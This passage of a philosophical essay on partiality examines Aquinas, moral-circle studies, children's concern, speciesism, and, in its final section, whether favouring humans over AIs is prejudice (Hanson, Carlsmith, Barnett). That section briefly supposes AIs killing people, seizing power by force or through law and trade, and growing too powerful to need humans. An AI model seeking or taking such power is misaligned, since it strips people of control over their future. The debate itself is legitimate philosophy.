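Aquinas discusses practical help in a later article, online at CCEL as *Whether we ought to do good to those*. He compares us to a fire, which heats the nearest things most, and says that we should help those closest to us, other things being equal. But in some cases we ought to help a stranger in extreme need before a father whose need is less urgent. When one person is closer and the other needier, Aquinas says no general rule can settle whom to help, so we need a prudent person's judgement.

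Medicine is a necessity of life, so Aquinas gives your unknown half-brother a better claim to the dose than most modern theories do. Your business partner would come first only in business matters. Your former neighbour has a claim of gratitude, which Aquinas thinks you should weigh along with closeness of connection. The stranger would gain more than any of them, and a prudent person would have to decide whether 6 units against 4 is enough to put the stranger first. Aquinas favours relatives partly because the tie of descent can never end, but an abusive father's tie to his daughter can't end either, and that gives her no reason to put him first.

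Aquinas therefore supports Vance's claim that love has an order, but he does not support making foreigners wait until everyone nearer has enough. A refugee whose life is in danger could come before a fellow citizen who wants a tax cut.

Oderberg (2021), in *The order of charity*, defends a ranking closer to Vance's. It begins with one's spouse, children, parents and siblings, and ends with people in the same country and then everybody else. Like Aquinas, Oderberg makes exceptions for severe need. He argues that there is no limit to how many people we can wish well, but that loving someone fully also means being ready to do them good. Such readiness makes sense only to the extent that we have some control over their lives, and we usually have more over the lives of people close to us.

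Like Jackson's argument about the police squad, this depends on how much we can do for people. A woman may have little control over her stubborn brother's health but be able to protect a child abroad from malaria with a small donation. Oderberg replies that control also depends on emotional bonds, and he allows that an aid worker can make herself close to strangers by travelling to them. Governments are a harder case for Oderberg, because a government deciding whether to deport someone has almost complete control over what happens to that person next, so on this argument the person is not remote.

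### The heatmap

The worry behind Vance's factual claim is at least as old as Charles Dickens's *Bleak House*, in which Mrs Jellyby devotes herself to a project in Africa while her own children go dirty and hungry. Dickens called the chapter that introduces her "Telescopic Philanthropy".

The modern evidence usually comes from a single figure in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* (Waytz, Iyer and colleagues, 2019), which reported seven studies of how American liberals and conservatives distribute their concern. Compared with conservatives, liberals expressed more concern for friends relative to family, and for the world relative to the nation. These are differences between the two groups, so liberals may still care more about their families than about their friends.

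In one task, people saw a set of rings representing their *moral circle*, the beings they think deserve moral concern. The rings ran from immediate family at the centre, through friends, compatriots, everyone in the world and all mammals, to everything in existence. According to Big Think, participants clicked on the ring their own circle extended to. Waytz and colleagues then coloured the rings by where people had clicked. The brightest area was close to the centre for conservatives and much further out for liberals.

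Each click marked the outer edge of a person's concern. Suppose a woman would give up a kidney for her sister and would also sign a petition against cruelty to whales. She would click somewhere around the ring for mammals, and the picture would not show that she cares more about her sister. Many people on social media nevertheless took the bright areas to show whom each group cares about most. *Viral heatmap gets it wrong* (Dolan, 2026) reports that right-wing commentators and the Department of Homeland Security have used the picture to suggest that liberals care more about strangers and animals than about their own families.

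The clicks also leave unclear whether people have no concern for those outside their circle or just much less, a question raised in the data analysis on the blog *Moral circles* (2024). A man who clicks on "friends" may think that he owes foreigners nothing, or he may think that they matter but are not his responsibility. So it would be unfair to conclude from the picture that conservatives are indifferent to foreigners, and just as unfair to conclude that liberals are indifferent to their children.

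### Free ratings and a hundred points

Testing the claim of inversion properly requires asking people how much they care about each group separately. Law, Bae and colleagues did this in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* (2026), published in *Political Psychology*. Participants rated relatives, foreigners, animals and others from 0 (outside their moral boundary) to 3 (in their inner circle), and could give everyone a 3. In the last study, the same people also divided 100 points of moral concern among the groups, so giving more to one meant giving less to another.

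| US adults | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, nationally representative | Free ratings, short list | Those close to them came first in almost every political group |
| 3,201, from four online samples | Free ratings, longer list | Family and friends came first for liberals and conservatives |
| 899, with similar numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives | Free ratings | Those close to them came first in every group |
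| The same 899 | 100 points to divide | They still came first, but liberals gave them slightly fewer points than conservatives did |

When people could rate everyone freely, those who cared more about distant others did not care less about people close to them. In the nationally representative sample, people who rated human outgroups highly tended to rate their relatives highly too. Liberals' concern extended further, but they did not care less about those closest to them. Trade-offs appeared only when people had to divide 100 points. Liberals then gave more than conservatives to plants and future generations, and had fewer points left for family and friends.

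The one exception to the general pattern went against Vance's claim. Dolan explains that very conservative people in the representative sample showed no clear gap between their concern for those close to them and their concern for outgroups, because they rated their relatives slightly lower than other people rated theirs. This result did not recur in the last study, and Law treats it as a lead for further research rather than a firm finding.

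The political differences were also small. Dolan quotes Law as saying that ideology often explained only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in concern for distant others, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.10 to 0.17. A person's ideology alone is therefore a poor guide to how much they care about distant others.

The points do not measure love better than the ratings do. For example, three imaginary people might each divide their points in proportion to their ratings.

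| | Family | Foreigners | Animals | Family's share of 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 3 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| Owen | 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Tess | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

*Invented ratings from 0 to 3.*

Priya cares as much about her family as Owen does about his, yet she gives hers half as many points. Tess cares much less about her family than Priya does, but gives them all her points because she cares about nobody else.

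The ratings have weaknesses. If nearly everyone gives their family a 3, the scale can't distinguish a son who phones his mother every day from one who phones only at Christmas. Some people also give high marks to everything, which would make concern for relatives and concern for strangers appear correlated even if they weren't. And answering required no sacrifice, so a parent who neglects her children for distant causes would probably still give them a 3. Law and colleagues want to repeat the test with decisions that require people to give something up. So far they have shown that hardly any group of Americans says it puts strangers first, which is enough to refute the popular reading of the heatmap.

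### "Telescopic altruism"

In *Against The Concept Of Telescopic Altruism* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people who find this pattern are usually comparing different things. People of all political views care more about dramatic killings than about slow health crises, so an American may be angrier about 50,000 deaths in Gaza than about a similar number of opioid deaths at home. To find out whether she puts foreigners first, we should ask how she would feel if an army killed 50,000 of her neighbours.

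Scott Alexander thinks that nearly everyone cares more about neighbours than strangers, and that the real disagreement is about how much more. In his example, people who care a million times more about their neighbours than about people in Gaza accuse others, who care only a thousand times more, of putting strangers first. Both groups give a neighbour far more weight than a stranger, but the accusation lets the first group avoid explaining why a thousand is too low.

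He also objects to drawing moral conclusions from the 100 points, which Waytz and colleagues used before Law and colleagues did. Any points you give your cousin leave fewer for your child, but nobody thinks that being kind to a cousin wrongs a child. This is right about kindness, which most people can show to both, but less convincing about money. A father who pays his nephew's university fees may be unable to pay his daughter's, and she would have reason to complain.

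He proposes replacing telescopic altruism with "correlated altruism", the view that all compassion has the same source, so people who are kind to those far away are more likely to be kind to those nearby. He starts from a remark by the humorist Dave Barry that people who treat you well but are rude to waiters aren't really nice. The positive correlations in Law and colleagues' ratings fit this view. His own evidence is weaker. He points out that Democrats, who are more likely to favour food aid abroad, also favour free school lunches at home, but he admits that this probably reflects their general beliefs about government. Supporting either programme also takes most people away from their families for very little time.

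### What young children think

Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, thought loving "the little platoon we belong to" was the first step toward loving one's country and mankind. Mencius had a similar view of family affection. Singer also describes a circle of concern that widens from family and tribe to all human beings, though he thinks reason widens it. If concern starts at home and has to spread from there, we would expect young children to have the narrowest circles.

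In some respects, younger children have wider moral circles than older ones. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that mostly cover children between five and ten. In one, children from five countries heard about a child who was hungry or had fallen over, and about a bystander who was the child's parent, a friend or a stranger. The youngest children in every country tended to say that any of these people had to help. In Germany and the United States, older children thought only the parent had to. In India and Japan, older children generally still expected friends and strangers to help, and in Uganda they were even more likely than younger children to say that friends and strangers had to.

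Distance made a similar difference in the United States. Whether the bystander was near or far away, younger children were more likely than older children and adults to say that he had to help. The younger children's reasons were about how badly off the victim was, for example that she might have broken her leg. Older children more often said that people can choose what to do. The younger children were also more generous toward animals.

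These results count against the idea that concern for strangers must grow out of a narrower concern for family. But young children may believe that everyone must help simply because their parents and teachers say so. Marshall and colleagues also suggest that they may not yet understand that helping one person can leave less for another. In the studies of family and distance, the children judged cases with only one person in need, so they did not have to choose between two.

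Children are less impartial when they do have to choose. Graham, Waytz and colleagues (2017), in *Centripetal and centrifugal forces in the moral circle*, cite an experiment in which three-year-olds decided how to share out resources and gave more to siblings and friends than to strangers. They conclude that everyone feels both an inward pull toward their own people and an outward pull toward equal concern, and that both appear very early in life. On this view, political arguments about the moral circle partly reflect a conflict that each person feels.

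### When people have to divide what they have

The largest survey in this field also used a fixed budget. The economists Alexander Cappelen, Benjamin Enke and Bertil Tungodden asked about 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide hypothetical sums of money between members of their own groups and strangers. They call people who divide the money more equally "universalists", and found that universalism varies widely within and between countries. Marshall and colleagues cite the survey, among other research, as evidence that most people care mainly about friends and family, and that conservatives tend to have a narrower circle of concern than liberals.

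The survey measures how people divide their help rather than how much they care, since someone who splits $100 equally between a neighbour and a foreigner may care a great deal about both or hardly at all about either. The best evidence for Vance's side comes from an earlier American survey by Enke and two colleagues. Universalists said they gave more to global charities and less to local ones, and they reported having fewer friends and spending less time with them. Their wide concern may have drawn them away from their friends, or they may have had few friends to begin with and so less reason to favour their own circle.

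Weights raise the same difficulty, because a weight measures how much you value a benefit to someone relative to the same benefit to a stranger. Suppose you value a unit of benefit to your daughter as much as a unit to yourself, and ten times as much as a unit to a stranger. Your daughter's weight is then 10. If you come to care twice as much about strangers, her weight falls to 5. Your partiality has halved, even though you love her no less and would still give up just as much of your own welfare for her.

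She could still lose by it. Suppose a stranger would gain seven times as much as she would from the same dose of medicine. You would give it to her if you counted her interests ten times as much as the stranger's, but to the stranger if you counted them only five times as much. Vance is right that wider concern can leave people nearby worse off, since in cases like this there is no other way for it to help strangers. But in everyday life the family need not lose anything. A father who cancels his golf club membership to pay for mosquito nets takes nothing from his daughter. If he takes the money from her university fund, she does lose, and he will have to explain to her why the people he helped needed it more.

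## Whether humans may favour their own species

The father who buys mosquito nets with his golf money is helping human strangers. Few people would expect him to spend it on helping battery hens instead, even if that relieved more suffering. Yet kinship, shared interests and good will give only weak support for favouring our own species, because an animal can meet more of these three grounds than a human does.

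| | Kinship | Shared interests | Good will toward you |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human stranger on another continent | Very distant | Hardly any | None so far |
| Your dog | Far more distant | You share a home | Affection, at least |
| A visitor from another planet who once rescued you | None | None | Yes |

Suppose you have one dose of medicine, which would give a human stranger 4 units of benefit and your dog 6. Most people would say that the stranger should have it, which means counting each unit of benefit to the dog as less than two-thirds of a unit to the stranger. Shared interests and good will both favour the dog. Of the three grounds, only kinship could support the stranger, and this stranger may be about as distantly related to you as a human can be.

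### Singer's charge

Singer popularised the word *speciesism* in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Jaquet, in *Speciesism and Tribalism*, defines it as discrimination based on species, which means giving similar interests different weight depending on the species of whoever has them. If a nap would do Kate the cat as much good as a bath would do Hugh the human, a speciesist gives Hugh's bath more weight. Singer thinks this is the same kind of mistake as racism. He doesn't want us to treat cats and people alike, since their interests differ. A slap that would hurt a baby may hardly bother a horse, but a blow that hurt the horse as much as the slap would hurt the baby would be just as bad.

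Some members of the oppressed groups in this comparison find it dehumanising, according to *Racism, Speciesism, and the Argument from Analogy* (2024). But the main argument against speciesism doesn't need the comparison. People usually defend their treatment of animals by saying that humans can reason, speak and think about their own lives. Some humans with very severe cognitive disabilities can't, and their mental capacities are no greater than a pig's. Nobody thinks we may farm them. Anyone who says that only capacities matter must therefore either accept treating these people as we treat pigs or stop treating pigs that way. Otherwise, they must say that being human counts in itself.

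Jaquet thinks this shows that most people are speciesists. Some philosophers have begun to question that claim, and *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really* (2025) defends it. Whether speciesism is wrong is a separate question. Shelly Kagan, usually a fierce critic of partiality, thinks Singer has not shown that it is. BioEdge (2025) reports Kagan's objection. When someone says human pain matters more than equally bad animal pain, Singer replies that "pain is pain" and calls the view a prejudice, and Kagan asks what the argument for this is. He thinks it would be hard to defend drawing the line at sentience, the capacity to feel, by anything but intuition. A speciesist relies on intuition too, so Singer needs a reason to trust one intuition over the other.

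### Williams's aliens

Bernard Williams agreed that we favour humans simply for being human, and saw nothing wrong with it. In his posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice*, he argued that we can favour humans because they are more important to us, without believing that they are important to the universe, which has no point of view. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational they are.

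Williams also thought that this attitude works differently from racism. Racists who had to defend themselves seldom relied on race alone, and instead made false claims about intelligence or character. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason on its own. Our having languages and literatures doesn't obviously explain why we may eat pigs. Someone who says that a world with literature is simply better would have to explain why it is better than a world with more of the wonderful variety of insects. Williams admitted that this difference from racism does not prove the attitude innocent. It also doesn't answer the racist who claims no superiority for his race.

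Williams then imagined aliens, wiser and kinder than we are, who conclude that the world would be better if they painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities, or got rid of us altogether. According to *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016), he suspected that his opponents might collaborate with the aliens, because by their own standards resisting would look like one more selfish prejudice. Williams thought the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011). He compared the resisters to a people defending its culture against a conqueror, and concluded that loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea we already have. He was well aware that lies and violence often accompany such loyalties.

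I think most people would resist the aliens, but they wouldn't need loyalty to their species to justify it. The aliens plan to kill or alter people who have done them no wrong and have not agreed to it. A traveller from a third planet, with no stake in the outcome, could take our side for that reason. The example is awkward for someone who would do anything that increases the total good, but much less so for Kant or Scanlon. To test loyalty to our species, we need a case without an aggressor, such as a damaged spaceship on which you can save either a human stranger or an equally sensitive alien with twice as long to live. Many people would probably save the human, but I doubt they would be as sure of that choice as they are about resisting the invasion.

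Williams also argued against the idea of an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering equally. He thought that anyone who did this would find it unbearable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer answered that the observer would feel all the happiness too. Grau replied that no sane person could bear so much suffering, whatever pleasures came with it. That may be true, but we can count people equally without feeling what they feel, as a casualty doctor can when treating the worst injuries first.

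The Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu objected that species is an arbitrary matter of chromosomes or of who can interbreed. He imagined discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably wouldn't mind very much, which he took to show that species doesn't matter to us. Grau answers that Williams meant "human being" in the everyday sense, not the biological one, and that our silicon neighbours would count as human in that sense. This is a fair reply, but it changes the reason for favouring humans. If the silicon people share no ancestors with us, we include them because they live among us and live as we do. That reason is closer to shared interests than to kinship, and it also applies, to a small degree, to dogs.

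Favouring humans also need not mean despising everyone else. In *Slandering Speciesism*, Roger Wertheimer points out that people have thought being human is enough to give someone our moral status, but not that it is necessary. Audiences readily accept the aliens in the *Star Wars* cantina as their moral equals, but presumably because the aliens talk, joke and make plans. If such capacities can give an alien full moral status, we have to ask what status a pig's capacities give it.

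### "Of human born"

Scanlon's defence, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is more limited. On his theory we must be able to justify our conduct to others, so people who can't understand or assess reasons seem to be left out. Scanlon answered that their being "of human born" gives us a strong reason to include them, because they are born to us or to other people to whom we owe justification. He did not think it a prejudice to recognise that this reason doesn't extend to animals with similar capacities, though those animals may have other claims on us.

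This argument appeals to kinship, but you need not be closely related to a disabled girl yourself. It is enough that she is the child of someone to whom you already owe justification. This explains well why her parents' neighbours should treat her as one of them, but less well what we would owe a disabled man whom scientists had made from scratch, without human parents. Most people would think he had the same claims as she has.

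McMahan doubts that belonging to the same species is the right kind of relationship to justify partiality. Sisters usually share a life, whereas members of a species may have only their biology in common, as members of a race do. The rest of us have reason to respect the special relationship between a severely disabled boy and his parents, but this doesn't show that we have such a relationship with him.

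Defenders of Williams reply that our practices show how much being human matters to us. The philosopher Cora Diamond, for example, observed that we don't eat our dead. McMahan concedes, in a passage that Grau quotes, that his view makes it hard to justify treating human and animal bodies differently, and he asks whether this is a problem for his view or for the practices. For the dead, I think the problem is with his view, since hardly anyone would give up burying people because of a theory. But we can honour a human corpse without taking anything from an animal.

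Even if species membership justifies some partiality, we still need to know how much. Suppose a chicken dinner gives you 1 unit more pleasure than a vegetarian one, and the chicken suffers 200 units from living in a cage. To justify the dinner on balance, you would have to weight your own pleasure more than 200 times as heavily as the chicken's suffering, and few partialists would go that far even for their children. McMahan also thinks that partiality gives us more licence to help than to harm. If the same holds between species, we may rescue a human before a pig, but we need some other justification for killing the pig.

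### Distant cousins

The most direct way to base species preference on kinship is to treat humanity as a very large family. All living humans have a more recent common ancestor with one another than with any living animal. If relatedness gives us reasons to help our brothers, perhaps it gives us weaker reasons to help all humans, and even weaker ones, or none, to help animals. This argument avoids the problem about capacities, because someone with a severe disability is as closely related to us as anyone else.

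*Genealogical Relationships Do Not Support Indirect Speciesism* tests the appeal to kinship with two imagined visitors. The first introduces himself as your seventh cousin, meaning you share an ancestor eight generations back. He is in serious financial trouble through no fault of his own, and a large loan from you would probably save him. The second needs the same loan for the same reasons, but he has no ancestors because scientists built him out of nonliving material. They died without telling anyone, and he was adopted by mistake and has lived an ordinary life, unaware of his origin. If all life on Earth has a single origin, you are more closely related to an earthworm than to him.

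It seems obvious that you have no more reason to help your seventh cousin than to help the second man. If relatedness that close makes at most a negligible difference, more distant relatedness can't make a large one, since nobody thinks reasons of kinship get stronger as relatives get more distant. By one estimate, the most distantly related living humans are fiftieth cousins. Relatedness therefore gives us almost no reason to favour most of humanity.

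Hamilton's rule supports the same conclusion. Its measure of kinship, relatedness, falls from 1/8 between first cousins to 1/32,768 between seventh cousins, so selection would favour helping a seventh cousin only if the cousin gained more than 32,768 times what the helper lost.

A defender of the argument could say that many people would feel they had more reason to help a long-lost brother they had never known than the man with no ancestors, which might suggest that descent does count for something. The paper answers that such help supports a useful social norm. People benefit a great deal from belonging to a small group whose members put one another first, which families usually provide, but very little from having thousands of distant cousins who each favour them slightly, while needier strangers lose out. This gives your unknown half-brother a better claim to the medicine than most of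 the other arguments do. But that claim rests on the good that the norm does, so an impartialist like Hooker could accept it.

In *Indirect Defenses of Speciesism Make No Sense*, Jaquet objects more generally that a feature can justify only discrimination based on that feature. If relatedness is what matters, we should favour others according to how closely they are related to us. We should then prefer near cousins to remote ones and chimpanzees to parrots, and we would have no reason to draw the line at our own species.

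### The roots of species preference

Even if none of these arguments succeeds, a speciesist can still rely on the strong intuition that humans matter more. Jaquet tries to undermine this intuition by tracing it to *tribalism*, our tendency to favour members of our own groups. He compares our position to that of Pam, who comes home from a party and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table. She then remembers eating mushrooms that cause hallucinations of marsupials. There might still be a kangaroo, but she no longer has good reason to think so.

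Jaquet argues that people divide humans from animals much as they divide their own groups from others. Young children in many cultures believe that humans are not animals. In one experiment, British participants matched names with animal words such as "pet" and "wild" or human words such as "person" and "citizen", and they linked French names to the animal words more often than they did English names. People also feel more empathy for abused animals that are closer to us in evolution. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an impartial person might also care more about an ape than an alligator, given the ape's richer mental life.

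Jaquet gives two reasons for distrusting beliefs that come from tribalism. The first is the general evolutionary argument that selection would have given us such beliefs whether or not they were true. The second, which doesn't depend on evolution, is that tribalism has produced many false beliefs, above all racist ones, and that people who accept speciesist claims are also more likely to accept racist and sexist ones. He sets aside duties to family and friends, which he traces to the favouring of kin and the exchange of favours, though he suspects that the evolutionary argument may undermine those duties too.

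I think the second reason is better, but it leaves out how the idea of a common humanity has helped people. Manchester United supporters became more willing to help a Liverpool fan after thinking about football fans in general. Similarly, people have often overcome contempt for foreigners by reminding themselves that foreigners are human too. If tribalism leads people both to despise foreigners and to care about all humans, it has produced some true beliefs as well as false ones.

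Jaquet also thinks that many people love animals but eat them, and believe that animals matter less because this eases their discomfort. He proposes subtracting the confidence that comes from each bad source. If someone is 90 per cent sure that humans matter more, and 30 points of this come from tribalism and 25 from discomfort about eating meat, only 35 per cent would be left. Jaquet expects the true figure to be below half, but nobody has measured how much each source contributes. He accepts that his argument alone does not show that animals matter equally. It removes the main evidence that they don't, leaving opposing intuitions, such as that we may not neglect peaceful, intelligent aliens just because they aren't human.

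### Artificial minds

The same dispute has come up about artificial intelligence (AI). In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson attributed much of the fear of AI to an instinctive fear of strange and powerful outsiders. He thinks this instinct makes sense against rivals who live alongside us, but that future AIs are our descendants, and that natural selection favours creatures that indulge their descendants, including very different ones. By "genes" he means whatever parts of us shape our behaviour and that of our descendants. He argues that in humans these are now mostly cultural, and that we are giving AIs our art, humour, laws and love of liberty.

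When some people told Hanson that this was only a metaphor, he replied in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he meant it literally. He says that in the general theory of selection, a thing's descendants are any similar things that it causes to exist and that tend to produce more of the same. On this definition, a novelist's descendants include her novels and the writers she influences. If you kick a pebble and it knocks another along, the second pebble is technically your descendant too, though not a valuable one.

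Readers objected that evolutionary biologists almost always use the word for biological offspring. One added that even if the word can cover AIs, it doesn't follow that we should care about them as we care about our children. That objection seems decisive to me. Parents don't love their daughter because she satisfies a definition, and a writer who has never met the novelist has no claim on her medicine. Hanson also relies on what natural selection favours, which is no better a moral principle here than it was in Hamilton's rule.

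His case would be stronger if he compared AIs to adopted children, who inherit their parents' culture but not their genes. People who create an AI with feelings might owe it something because they have taken charge of it, whether or not it is their descendant.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to Hanson's charge of prejudice. As he reconstructs it, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill people, seize power or fill the future with things of no value. Hanson thinks these expectations are wrong and that only favouritism toward one's own group could therefore explain the difference. Carlsmith agrees that we should be wary of mistaking the unfamiliar for the dangerous, but argues that if Bob likes murdering people and you don't, you may reasonably fear Bob's gaining power. He says the people who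 worry most about AI are generally happy to care about its welfare and don't mind that it runs on silicon. They care about how AIs would act and what they would value, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson has given too little reason to expect AIs' values to resemble ours.

Hanson therefore relies on kinship in a very broad sense, while Carlsmith relies on something close to intentions. But fearing what someone may do is different from discounting his interests. Anyone who knew Bob's character could try to keep him from power, but Bob's headaches would still matter as much as before. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are among the people most afraid of AI, agree with Carlsmith on this point. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares their love for friends and neighbours to what they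 would feel for strange and alien minds.

Carlsmith agrees with Hanson that human values have changed a great deal since ancient Greece and may change as much again even without AI. If we may shape the values of AIs because we would hate what they might otherwise become, the same argument seems to justify shaping the values of our great-grandchildren. Carlsmith doesn't think this shows that we should leave either alone, but he shares some of Hanson's unease about controlling them.

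Others defend or reject loyalty to humans more directly. The online essay *It's OK to be biased towards humans* maintains that we need no justification for putting humans first. This resembles Jeske's view of intimacy, except that it doesn't depend on people being close to one another. In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Matthew Barnett says the priority many people give to preserving the human species is probably a bias. He thinks that future AIs will probably have interests that matter morally, and that being made of silicon is no reason to discount them. He would still regard the death of every human as a devastating tragedy, because billions of people would lose their lives. In his comments on the forum LessWrong, Barnett puts people alive today ahead of the vast numbers who might live in the distant future. He also says there that he objects to AIs taking power by force, but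 much less to their gaining it through law and trade.

Someone who wants to be loyal to "us" must decide who that includes. In one online exchange, a participant described morality as something a group invents for its own benefit, and complained that another was defending a morality that helped nobody in their coalition. The other replied that he felt much more loyalty to people now alive than to the human species with all its possible descendants. If the coalition was to include future beings, he saw more practical advantage in allying with AIs, since they would probably be far more powerful than any biological descendants. He added that he did not really think morality came from such bargains.

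Loyalty to all human descendants rests on kinship, but most of them will be too distantly related to us for kinship to count for much. Loyalty to people now alive can draw on shared institutions and, for some of them, on friendship and family, but for most it too needs some other basis. A coalition with AIs would rest on shared interests, so it would share the weakness of Gauthier's bargain, which excludes those with nothing to offer. If AIs became powerful enough to need nothing from us, all humans would be in that position, and we would have to hope that AIs cared about us for some other reason.
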